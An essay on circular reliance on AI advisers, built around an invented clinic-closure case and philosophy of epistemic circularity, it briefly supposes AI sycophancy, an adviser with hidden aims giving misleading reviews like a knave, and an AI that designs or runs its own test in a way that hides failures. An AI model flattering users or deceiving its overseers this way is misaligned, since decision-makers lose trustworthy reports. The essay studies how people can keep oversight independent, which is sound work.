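# Asking an AI whether to trust its own advice: circular reliance and the checks that break it

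## How reliance on an AI adviser becomes circular

Reliance on an AI adviser becomes circular when a person doubts a system's recommendation and settles the doubt by trusting the same system. A recommendation about a skin rash, a contract or the closure of a factory raises further questions: whether it is sound, how to find out before acting on it, and how to carry it out. The easiest way to get answers is to ask the same system, and its second reply will usually read as fluently as the first. But anyone who doubts a recommendation also doubts, at least a little, the system that produced it, and the value of that system's reassurance depends on the reliability the person is already unsure of.

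Human advisers pose the same problem. A surgeon who recommends an operation is not the best judge of whether surgeons recommend too many operations. Patients deal with this by seeing a second doctor, and companies by hiring outside auditors. People are more tempted to skip the outside check with AI, because one system can give the advice, criticise it, design a trial of it and manage the project in an afternoon, at almost no cost.

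The *adviser* is the AI system that makes the recommendation. The *decision-maker* is the person or body that must accept, reject or carry out that recommendation. A *review question* is a question about whether to trust the advice, how to test it, or how to implement it. An *independent check* is a test whose result does not depend on the adviser being right or honest, and that does not share the adviser's errors.

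Asking an AI about its own advice is circular only when the person relies on its answer to decide whether to trust that advice. A hospital manager might ask an AI why it prefers one supplier, be told that the other charges more, and call the other supplier to ask for its prices. This is not circular, because the manager uses the AI's answer to decide what to check and relies on what the supplier says.

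### Leaders who consult AI

Nobody knows how often people in charge ask an AI whether to trust its own advice, but there is better evidence that they consult AI and that many of them trust it a good deal. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work, at companies with at least 100 employees, for its AI Pulse study. Peck (2026) reported in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, an article for Axios, that 32.8% of executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers below executive rank and 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. The sample included only 503 executives, so even with perfectly random sampling their figure could be off by about four points either way, and the small gap between executives and managers means little. The gap between both groups and staff who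 manage nobody is far too large to be explained by chance.

This trust is self-reported, and as Peck points out, the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI advice on important decisions. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, cites 2025 research by the software company SAP in which 74% of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice, more than double Charter's figure for a different comparison.

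Batchelder also reports that in the Charter survey, 81% of executives say they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives are 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubt. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives are less afraid that they will lose their jobs over a mistake. The 81% could also include executives who fact-check an answer by pasting it back into the chatbot and asking whether it is correct, so the survey doesn't show how many of the checks were independent.

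*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a TIME account of a December 2025 meeting at which President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. According to an official who was present, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would likely celebrate. The United States captured Maduro a month later, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. The celebrations were evidence from outside Grok, but they were weak evidence, because some Venezuelans would probably have celebrated even if the forecast had been wrong and many more had been angry. The forecast also covered only the public's reaction, which is one part of whether the operation was wise.

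In her TIME essay *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". If she is right, the circle may start with the leader's own opinion, which passes through the AI and returns looking like a second source.

Not every use of AI as a reviewer is circular. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, began using AI for second "opinions" on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. The first opinion can come from the judge, a dictionary or the parties' lawyers, and the AI adds another. In Elliott's example, a finance chief puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on it. This is circular only if the marketing chief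 wrote the campaign with ChatGPT.

### Three forms of the loop

An invented case shows how reliance on an AI can become circular at different stages of a decision. A health ministry can no longer afford all sixty of its rural clinics, so it asks an AI which ones to merge. Using staffing records, patient numbers and a road map, the AI produces a plan to close eleven clinics and move their patients to larger ones nearby. Nobody at the ministry has noticed that the plan relies on a mistake in the map, which shows a river crossing as open all year. The crossing floods for several months, during which some patients will be unable to reach their new clinic.

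The minister's office asks the adviser to go over its plan again and say how confident it is. This is *self-review*, the adviser's own assessment of its advice. It may well be useful, for example by correcting a sum or warning that the patient numbers for two clinics are out of date. But the AI uses the same map for the second pass, so it still treats the crossing as open and the plan still looks sound. If the minister then signs because the AI has confirmed its plan, she is relying on the AI's own word that its advice is right.

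**Asking the AI how to test its advice.** A more cautious official asks the AI to design a pilot. The AI proposes merging two pairs of clinics for six months and judging the result by the cost per consultation. This measure can improve even when patients lose access to care. Suppose each merger cuts running costs by 30%, and a tenth of consultations are lost because people cannot get to the new clinic. The cost per consultation falls to 0.70/0.90, or about 78%, of what it was, which the pilot records as a 22% improvement. If a quarter of consultations are lost, the pilot still shows an improvement of about 7%. The measure registers a failure only if more than 30% of consultations are lost.

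A pilot during the rainy months could have exposed the problem if it had tracked the share of all diabetic patients living in the area who had been seen in the past quarter. The AI need not have avoided that design on purpose. It had planned the clinics as a question of cost and capacity, and it designed the test the same way. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel describes a similar problem in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026). When a company asks an AI about entering a new market, the leadership team often first sees the problem as a short list of strategic directions. The team can test three options rigorously without asking whether they were the right ones to consider.

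**Letting the AI run the test or the implementation.** The ministry now gives the AI access to the clinics' weekly returns. The AI collects them, decides which are too incomplete to count, writes the report for the minister and, if the result is favourable, sends out the transfer notices for the remaining clinics. Even a well-chosen measure may then fail, for example if a clinic cut off by the flood sends in patchy returns and the AI drops them as missing data. Once the leases have ended and the nurses have moved, the ministry also has nothing to compare the new arrangement with, and reversing the change costs more than continuing with it.

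Organisations are already handing AI some of this work. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Nearly 90% gave AI agents some decision-making role in their organisations, but only 66% trusted such agents. The 90% figure is weak evidence on its own, because "some role" could cover anything from sorting invoices to closing clinics, and SAS, which commissioned the survey, sells software. The gap between use and trust is more interesting, because it means that many people work in organisations that delegate decisions to systems those people do not trust. AI developers also now use AI models to help assess AI models.

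The circularity is harder to notice when the adviser does more of the work. A minister who asks the AI whether it is right knows she has only its word. If she runs a pilot, she has figures from actual clinics and may feel that she no longer depends on the AI's opinion, even though the AI chose what to measure. If the AI also gathers the figures and acts on them, she may never learn that there was anything to question.

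### What a favourable review is worth

Each of these arrangements is a review that ends in approval or rejection, and elementary probability gives the value of an approval. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right before any review. Let *a* be the probability that the review approves advice that is right, and *b* the probability that it approves advice that is wrong. Then the chance that approved advice is right is

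pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The numerator of the fraction is the number of cases in which the review approves correct advice. The denominator is that number plus the number of cases in which the review approves wrong advice.

Suppose the adviser is right four times in five, so *p* = 0.8, and the review approves 95% of right advice, so *a* = 0.95. Out of 100 recommendations, 80 are right, and the review approves 76 of those. How many of the 20 wrong ones it approves depends on *b*.

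| b | Right advice approved | Wrong advice approved | Chance that approved advice is right | Chance that rejected advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 76 | 18 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 76 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

In the first row, *a* and *b* are equal, so the review approves wrong advice as often as right advice. For the decision-maker, the chance that the advice is right stays at 0.80 whatever the verdict, however long or thorough the review looks. A review with *b* = 0.90 is hardly better. Its approval raises the chance only to 0.81, and even after a rejection the advice is still more likely right than wrong. A review with *b* = 0.30 is useful, because approval raises the chance to 0.93 and a rejection is a good reason to stop.

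Equivalently, an approval multiplies the odds that the advice is right by *a*/*b*. The odds here start at 4 to 1 and rise to about 4.2 to 1 when *b* is 0.90, or about 12.7 to 1 when *b* is 0.30. Since *a* is already close to its maximum of 1, nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering *b*, the rate at which the reviewer approves bad advice. A reviewer that approves almost everything will have an excellent *a*, so someone who looks only at how it treats good advice will think well of it.

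In the formula, *b* is an average over different kinds of mistake. The adviser's self-review might catch most arithmetic errors but almost never catch an error in the map. For the mistake that matters in the clinic case, *b* would then be about as high as *a*, whatever the average. To estimate *b*, someone has to take a set of recommendations already known, on other grounds, to be wrong and count how many the review lets through. If a ministry asks the adviser to estimate its own *b* instead, it is still relying on the adviser to review itself.

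### Ways a review can fail

Several things can push *b* up towards *a*, or leave a decision-maker with the wrong idea of either. They often occur together.

*Shared error*, as in the map example, occurs when the reviewer repeats the adviser's mistake because it works from the same data, training or assumptions. Two sources have *correlated errors* when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and this may happen even with models from different companies. Dobra-Kiel expects whole industries to develop similar blind spots when their members rely on the same underlying models.

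A test that uses *criteria chosen to suit the advice* measures what the advice does well and leaves out what it does badly, as the pilot did by measuring cost per consultation. Even with accurate data and honest analysis, the result is nearly certain before anyone collects the data.

*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A minister who has already announced the mergers and asks whether the plan is sound may get a yes because of how she asked. A sceptical official may lead the same AI to abandon a good plan. The verdict then reflects the attitude of the person asking, so sycophancy can lower *a* as well as raise *b*.

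The adviser may also have *aims of its own*, meaning that its training or its maker's interests lead it to favour outcomes the decision-maker would not choose. Its reviews could be accurate on most subjects but misleading on the few where those aims are at stake. A good record on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to *b* on those few subjects.

Reliance on an AI adviser remains circular if the human reviewer approves its advice without examining it, because the approval adds nothing to the AI's own verdict. Experimenters have long studied a related habit called *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. A newer term, "cognitive surrender", describes people letting AI think for them (Constantin, *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, 2026).

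*False confirmation* means counting reports that descend from one source as if they came from several. Suppose the ministry receives three favourable reviews, each with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.30. If the reviews were independent, they would raise the odds from 4:1 to about 127:1, a probability above 0.99. If two of them merely restate the first, the probability remains 0.93, as it was after the first review. Constantin mentions Moot, an app in which five AI personas vote on a user's life decisions. If one model plays all five, a unanimous vote may carry little more weight than a single answer.

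*Loss of the skill needed to check* happens more slowly than the rest. People who no longer draw up plans themselves get worse at spotting what is wrong with a plan, and *b* rises over years, too gradually for any one review to look worse than the last. In the clinic case, this might begin when the last planner who has driven those roads in the rainy season retires and the ministry leaves the post empty because it now has an AI for that work.

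## The view that no adviser can vouch for itself

The strictest answer to circular reliance is that an adviser's own word should never settle whether to trust it. In an essay from 1785, published in a modern-English edition as *Judgment* (2006), Thomas Reid remarks that it would be ridiculous to settle a doubt about a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes, so the answer doesn't help tell them apart.

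Reid brought in the liar as a comparison, but he was more interested in perception, memory, reasoning and the other sources of belief. In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) takes Reid's most basic question to be whether it is rational to trust them.

Alston tries the most obvious way to show that perception is reliable, which is to take a large sample of beliefs that people have formed by looking and listening, and check each against the facts. Even if 97% turned out to be true, every entry in that record would itself depend on perception. To check the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, for example, somebody has to look out of the window, or at a photograph if a camera is used instead.

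Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. The premises only report what people believed and what was the case, so the conclusion isn't among them, as it would be in a crudely circular argument. But nobody can accept those premises without already treating perception as reliable, at least in practice. Such an argument can lead someone who has always relied on perception without thinking about it to believe explicitly that it is reliable. It cannot rationally persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since that person has no reason to accept the premises. An AI's self-review has the same weakness, so it is least useful to a decision-maker who seriously doubts the AI.

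### The fuel gauge and the red table

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who reasons in this kind of circle about her fuel gauge. *Tell Me You Love Me* (Michael Titelbaum, 2010) goes through the case step by step. The driver, Roxanne, has no evidence about whether her gauge works. One day it reads full, so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the reading and the tank agree. The next day it reads half full, so she believes that the tank is half full and notes another match. After many days she has a long list of matches and no mismatches, and she concludes that the gauge is accurate.

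The gauge is accurate, but Roxanne hasn't found that out. She never looked in the tank and only compared each reading with a belief she took from that same reading, so a broken gauge would have given her an equally perfect list of matches.

Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, roughly the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so a reliabilist seems forced to accept every step of her reasoning. Titelbaum shows that the problem remains even without the last step, where she generalises from a run of cases. If Roxanne somehow knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading with a single supposed match would be enough to "prove" that it was always right. The health ministry in the clinic example would repeat her mistake if it asked the AI how its last fifty recommendations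 had turned out and treated fifty reported successes as a track record.

Stewart Cohen's problem of *easy knowledge*, from 2002, arises even without a list of readings. A father tells his son that a table is red, and the boy worries that it may be a white table under red lights. The father replies that the table is red because it looks red, so it can't be white. His logic is valid, but a white table under red lights would look red too, and he has not checked the lights. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* recounts that Cohen thought such cases cast doubt on whether the father knew the table was red to begin with. The ministry would be reasoning the same way if it argued that the river crossing is open because the map shows it as open, and that the map is therefore not wrong about the crossing.

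The father's reply has a problem beyond begging the question against a worried child. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses a 2005 version in which Cohen removed the worry. The son accepts that the table is red, and not a white table lit by red lights, and is merely curious how his father knows. The father gives the same reply, and he still has learned nothing about the lights, even though he no longer has anyone to persuade.

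Cohen concluded that the trouble arises whenever a theory lets a source justify beliefs before the person has any justification for thinking the source reliable. David James Barnett goes further and argues that nobody may appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability. On this account, Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full. A ministry that agrees with Barnett and seriously doubts the AI therefore cannot disregard the AI's verdict on its plan and still rely on the AI's summary of the patient numbers.

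### Inquiries that could not have gone the other way

Titelbaum looks for the fault in the inquiry as a whole. If an investigation could not have counted against a claim, he argues, it cannot count in favour of the claim either. Before Roxanne gets into the car she can predict that, whatever the gauge reads, she will record a match. Titelbaum calls this a *no-lose investigation* and defines it by three conditions:

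- At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
- She knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows all three at once, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. The definition depends on what the investigator knows beforehand because many good investigations are in fact bound to succeed. Someone who drills directly above an oil field will find oil, but for all the driller knows, the well could be dry.

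In the approval formula, *a* and *b* both equal 1 for Roxanne's procedure, so the definition covers only the extreme case. A review that rejected one bad plan in a hundred would fall outside it and still be nearly worthless. The ministry's pilot also falls outside it, since a large enough loss of consultations would have registered as a failure. A decision-maker can still use the idea by asking, before the review begins, which findings would lead them to reject the plan and how likely those findings would be if the plan were bad.

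### Why a coherent adviser ranks itself first

David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) came to self-endorsement from the problem of choosing an inductive method, which is a systematic rule for turning evidence into degrees of belief. Anyone choosing would like the most accurate method, but estimating accuracy also takes an inductive method, and different methods may produce different rankings. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader would have to decide whose rankings to trust before using them.

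He calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Write E_C for an estimate made with method C, A(C) for the accuracy of that method, and *e* for the evidence. Then C is immodest when

E_C(A(C) | e) ≥ E_C(A(C′) | e)

for every rival method C′. Immodesty is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes".

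In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Adam Elga (2010) explains why the top ranking is unavoidable. He imagines that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row, and that a reader accuses the editors of making an exception for themselves. The editors can reply that they offer their ratings of toasters and cars as good ones, and that it would be inconsistent to do so while believing contrary ratings were better. So the self-ranking doesn't show that the editors are vain, but it doesn't show that the magazine is good either, because the editors of a bad magazine would have to rank it first for the same reason.

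Readers would learn more from a magazine that ranked itself below a rival than from one that ranked itself first. Lewis points out that if the editors rated a competitor as a best buy and their own magazine as unacceptable, readers could not go on trusting them completely. He concludes that immodesty is necessary for an adequate method but not sufficient. By the same reasoning, an AI that answers "yes, follow my plan" has told the ministry almost nothing, whereas a reply that a road engineer should look at the crossing first gives officials a reason to stop. That warning would lose its value if the AI attached it to every plan.

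Self-endorsement can also single out a method that nobody should use. Lewis examined a family of rules that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. The rules differ in how cautiously they learn, and each adds λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real ones. Suppose an inspector has visited one clinic and found it well run, and the only possibilities are well run and badly run. With λ = 2, the estimated chance that the next clinic is well run is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. With λ = 0, it is 1/1, which means certainty after one visit. Lewis calculated that exactly one rule in the family is immodest, and that when all the observations so far are of the same kind, it is the rule with λ = 0. Critics later replaced his way of estimating accuracy with one under which every rule in the family ranks itself first, so self-endorsement doesn't pick out any of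 them.

### The dishonest adviser

The crystal-gazer was presumably sincere. A dishonest adviser would give the same endorsement on purpose, as one of Titelbaum's examples illustrates. The King of England has heard from an unreliable source that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and otherwise must be invented to sound just as real. The penalty for disobedience is death, and some Italian nobles at court know the truth and could expose him. Giacomo talks all evening about his conquests. He really is a ladies' man and every tale is true, yet the king has learned nothing about the rumour, because an impostor would have told him much the same.

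The length and detail of Giacomo's answer make no difference, since he would have supplied them either way. Likewise, an AI whose training has led it to favour an outcome that the ministry would reject can tell officials that the plan serves patients and explain why at length, just as an AI without that leaning would. This argument assumes that the adviser lies flawlessly. Questioning a clumsy liar can help, because he may contradict himself. But it was simpler for the king to ask the Italian nobles.

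### Judging an instrument by its results

Someone who distrusts self-endorsements may prefer to look at an adviser's results. The sociologist Harry Collins (2016) recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that he began fieldwork among gravitational-wave researchers in 1972 and later coined the term *experimenter's regress* for a circle he found in their attempts to check one another. Allan Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, explains that a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

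Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, but they are so weak that they are very hard to measure. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported about seven signals a day from a large aluminium bar that would vibrate when the waves passed through it, far more than theories of the universe allowed. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's outline of Collins's account, reports that six other experiments found no waves, that Weber criticised all six, and that some of his own critics found fault with five of them. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But a working detector would register waves only if there were waves to register, and whether there were any was the point in dispute.

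The physicists Collins interviewed fell back on things like personality, university prestige and even nationality. Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could decide the matter. Feiten objects that people may use poor criteria even when better ones exist, which seems right.

Calibration may be a better check. Some of Weber's critics tested their detectors with electrostatic pulses and eventually persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors seemed to be at least as sensitive as his, and by 1975 most physicists accepted that he was wrong. Collins replies that this kind of calibration assumes that a pulse at one end of a bar affects it as a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar would. He thinks Weber weakened his own position by accepting that assumption. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron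 Collider*, Franklin disagrees and regards calibration as a reasonable way for physicists to validate results independently of how they interpret them.

The closest an AI adviser can come to calibration is a test on past cases with known outcomes. Such a test is far better than none, but Collins's worry still applies, because the past cases must resemble the new one in the respects that matter. A test on forty earlier clinic mergers, all in regions with good roads, would not show how the AI handles a crossing that floods. Someone other than the AI has to judge the resemblance. The ministry would also create a regress if it trusted the AI because the pilot succeeded, but threw out the figures from one bad site because they conflicted with the AI's advice.

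### What a novice can use

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The novice can get at least some of this evidence from sources other than the two experts. If decision-makers get all of it from one AI, each kind is useful only where they can check it elsewhere.

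A novice may still be able to check parts of an expert's argument. Goldman calls these statements *exoteric*, and those whose truth the novice cannot assess *esoteric*. The condition of a river crossing is exoteric because an official can go and look at it. For the esoteric parts, Goldman suggests watching the experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of expertise, because debaters and witnesses can acquire them by practice. A decision-maker with a single adviser has no such debate to watch, and if the AI writes both sides, it also determines which side fails to rebut the other.

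Agreement among experts may count for less than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let H be the claim in question, X the first expert and Y another who agrees. Then Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A reviewer's endorsement is evidence for an AI's plan only if he is more likely to endorse correct plans than mistaken ones. If he endorses 80% of both, his endorsement adds nothing, even though he disagrees with the AI one time in five. A reviewer can meet this condition without working separately from the AI, for example by reading its reasons, thinking of objections it missed and finding good answers to them. When an AI reports that most specialists would support its plan, the decision-maker cannot tell whether those specialists meet the condition, or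 even whether they exist.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that dependent agreement is always worthless, and thinks that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. At least one kind of case supports Coady. Followers who chose their guru carefully, after comparing him with others, give outsiders some reason to think well of him. A second copy of the same AI model did not choose the first in this way, so its agreement does not provide this kind of reason.

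Credentials reported by the AI are useful as leads, because if it reports that a medical regulator has approved it, the ministry can ask the regulator. But the AI's assurance that it has no stake in the matter is no better evidence than the man's word in Reid's example. Outside evidence about interests can be valuable, and the ministry can find out who built the AI and who profits from its use without asking it. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

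Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who cannot judge the expert's answers today could not have judged last year's either. His solution is that some answers become checkable with time. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. In the same way, the ministry could have the AI put in writing how many patients will reach their new clinic each month, and then have ministry staff count them. If the AI does the counting, the ministry is only checking the AI against itself, as Roxanne did with her list of matches.

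### How far the argument reaches

None of this shows that an adviser is unreliable. Roxanne's gauge is accurate, Giacomo's tales are true, and the man whose honesty people doubt may well be honest. Peter Lipton, in *Tracking Track Records*, makes a similar point about David Hume's argument on induction, the practice of inferring from past cases to new ones. Hume held that any inductive argument for induction is circular. He did not argue that induction is generally unreliable, and could not have done so without using an inductive argument himself. If a ministry concludes that a plan is bad merely because only the AI vouches for it, it is treating a lack of evidence as evidence against the plan.

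The demand for outside support can also go too far, because if every source needs support from another, the demand never ends and people are left with nothing to trust. Titelbaum cites James Van Cleve's argument that any theory strict enough to block Roxanne's reasoning is open to scepticism. Alston's notion of a *basic* source helps to show where this threat is serious. A source is basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. Perception and memory are plausibly basic, because people can't check them without using them at some point.

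A fuel gauge is not a basic source, because Roxanne can check it with a dipstick. Nor is an AI adviser, as long as officials can drive to the crossing, telephone the clinics and count the patients. They can refuse to accept its word for itself without becoming sceptics about everything. But they have to make sure that their check is independent of the adviser, and Titelbaum complains that philosophers have said very little about what makes a dipstick independent of a gauge. A second map can't check the first if both came from the same survey. And when nobody else can yet assess the advice, waiting for events to test it doesn't help someone who must decide today.

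Alston thinks a circular argument can still have some force. He argues that if perception can justify beliefs before anyone has shown it to be reliable, then a track record based on perception can justify the belief that perception is reliable, even though it would not persuade a complete sceptic.

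## The view that an adviser's account of itself can still be evidence

Alston, who named epistemic circularity, described the results of his inquiry as mostly optimistic. Philosophers who share his outlook hold that everyone reasons in a circle somewhere, and some think a source's account of itself can be evidence. If they are right, a decision-maker may learn something by questioning an AI about its plan, as long as the answers could have counted against the plan.

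### Why a ban on all circularity goes too far

If people could trust a source only after checking it against another, they would never finish checking and would know nothing. They have only a few basic sources, such as perception, memory and reasoning, so they would eventually come back to one they had already tried to check.

In 2003 James Van Cleve argued that people must choose between gaining knowledge of reliability rather too easily and having no knowledge at all. He preferred the first. He argued that people can't avoid the choice by supposing that beliefs justify one another once enough of them fit together, because they would still go through the same circular steps and would just gain the knowledge all at once at the end.

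Steup (2013) argues in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* that a strict ban would rule out even a good argument that one's car is reliable. An owner who points out that the car has started every morning this winter is trusting her memory of those mornings.

Van Cleve thought that only *externalism* could avoid scepticism. Externalism holds that something the believer is unaware of, such as the reliability of her eyesight, can justify her belief. Bergmann, in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, replies that several rival theories also avoid scepticism. The exception is a theory on which every belief needs a further judgement that something makes it appropriate, because that judgement would need another, and so on without end. A ministry would have the same problem if it let nobody use a check until another check had certified it.

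This is a good argument against rejecting every circular argument, but it gives little support to any particular one. Alston conceded that a crystal-gazer can also say that if her method is reliable, its record will show it. For a time he defended perception and memory on practical grounds, because people could give them up only with extreme difficulty, if at all. That defence doesn't apply to a ministry's AI, which the ministry could stop using next week.

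### Circularity with and without doubt

In 2004 Michael Bergmann proposed that whether circular reasoning is harmful depends on whether the person doubts the source. In the version from his 2006 book, which *Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy and Delaplante, 2011) quotes, circularity is harmful if the person "is or should be seriously questioning or doubting" the source beforehand, and harmless otherwise. Serious doubt means at least withholding judgement about whether the source is trustworthy.

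Bergmann illustrates the harmful kind with two jurors. One doubts whether a witness named Hank is trustworthy. The other mentions overhearing Hank say that he is, and the first juror declares the matter settled. The reasoning is absurd because the first juror already doubted anything Hank might say. By contrast, on Bergmann's account, someone who has never doubted her colour vision, and has no reason to, may use it to confirm that it works.

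Bergmann accepts that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about her own faculties. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he considers this a small concession because people don't have such doubts. Doubts about an AI's recommendation are far more common, and they are often why the decision-maker asks a review question. A minister who suspects that the AI's clinic plan is unsound, and so asks the AI whether it is sound, is in the first juror's position. Bergmann's definition also covers a minister who feels confident but *should* have doubts, for example because an official has told her that the map is out of date.

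If an official already has good outside evidence about the AI, asking it for a final assessment of its own reliability may be harmless. But most of her justification for trusting it then comes from the earlier evidence.

Critics think Bergmann is wrong to draw the line at doubt. Vogel's driver never doubted her fuel gauge. She had no idea whether it worked, and her list of matches was still worthless. Bondy and Delaplante argue that doubt makes no difference, and give the example of someone with a heavy cold who sniffs the milk to find out whether it has gone off. It smells fine, but it would smell the same to her if it were sour. A better test than doubt seems to be whether the result could have come out differently, which was also Titelbaum's concern. Some self-reports can pass this test.

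### How much a favourable answer is worth

Reid thought it ridiculous to ask a man whether he was honest. Keith DeRose replied that a faculty can sometimes reveal its own unreliability, so if it has the chance to do so and doesn't, that is some evidence of its reliability. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, works out how strong that evidence is. He holds that we should neither simply believe a questionable source nor ignore it altogether.

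In his example, Carol visits an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. She meets an islander who is equally likely to be either and asks whether he is a knight. Out of 100 such islanders, all 50 knights would say yes, and so would about 25 of the fools. A yes therefore raises the chance that he is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3.

If he said the same about a neighbour who was also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, the chance that the neighbour was a knight would rise to 3/4. The islander is less believable about himself because a fool can mistake a neighbouring knight for a fool or a neighbouring fool for a knight, but the only mistake he can make about himself is to say he is a knight.

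Suppose the island also has knaves, who always answer wrongly, and the three types are equally likely. Out of 300 islanders, 100 knights, 50 fools and 100 knaves would claim to be knights. A yes raises the chance that the islander is a knight from 33% to 40%, but it raises the chance that he is a knave by the same amount. Carol can still expect half of his answers to be right, as she could before she asked.

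A careless AI is something like a fool, and an AI with its own aims may be like a knave on subjects that affect those aims. The comparison with fools may be too favorable to the AI, since a fool denies being a knight half the time, while an AI may approve nearly everything it has written.

### Cross-examining a single witness

A longer conversation can be better evidence of reliability than a single yes. Steup calls it dogmatic to trust a witness merely because he says he is reliable, but thinks it can be legitimate to judge him by a rich body of testimony, provided one does so critically. A liar can easily say yes, but if he has to describe a whole evening, each new detail must fit everything he has already said and whatever the questioner happens to know about the weather or the last train.

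Some invented figures illustrate how quickly this evidence can accumulate. Suppose that each question has a 99% chance of producing no contradiction if the account is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. After ten questions, about 90% of true accounts would still be free of contradictions, but only 11% of false ones. If the odds that an account was true began at 4 to 1, ten answers without a contradiction would raise them to about 34 to 1, while a single one would raise them only to about 5 to 1.

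The calculation assumes that every question gives a false account another chance to fail. Questioning can expose an invented story this way, but a sincere mistake may be as consistent as the truth. In the clinic case, the AI is mistaken about the river crossing rather than lying. It works out journey times, ambulance routes and medicine deliveries from a map that shows the crossing as open, so its answers all agree with one another and further questions of this kind don't reveal the error.

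An official could still expose the mistake by asking a question whose answer she already knows, such as how long the school bus takes from a certain village in the wettest month. If the AI answers twenty minutes, and she knows the bus stops running when the river rises, she has found the mistake.

This works only if the AI cannot predict the questions. Otherwise it can prepare its answers, like a witness who has seen the questions in advance. An AI can usually see its earlier answers, so it can easily stay consistent within one conversation. The official can make consistency harder by asking related questions in separate conversations, without mentioning the plan.

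She also has to recognise an inconsistency. A minister who has never visited the region may not notice that two journey times cannot both be right, and asking the AI whether its answers are consistent would make her check circular again.

Finally, it must be possible for the AI to fail the check. Chatbots often respond to a challenge by apologising and giving a new figure. If the official accepts every correction, no wrong answer will count against the plan. She should decide beforehand how many wrong answers she will accept, and count only the AI's first answer to each question.

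A defender of the stricter view could point out that the useful evidence came largely from the bus timetable, and cross-examination is strongest when it draws on outside facts. But the official already knew the timetable and hadn't connected it to the plan. The AI's answer gave her something to compare with the timetable, which its general assurance that the plan was sound had not.

### Judging the answer and judging its source

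Even without outside facts to check it against, a detailed and consistent account can be evidence, but how strong depends on who gives it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith considers how people could evaluate research done by AI on making AI systems safe and getting them to behave as intended. He separates *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader can judge a physics textbook by following its arguments, or by looking into its authors' reputations and its peer review.

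Most real evaluations mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and coherent. The detective is also assuming that Bob couldn't invent a false story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. This already matters with present-day AI, which can produce pages of plausible detail in seconds. A decision-maker impressed by an AI's thorough account should ask how easily that AI could have written an equally thorough account of a bad plan.

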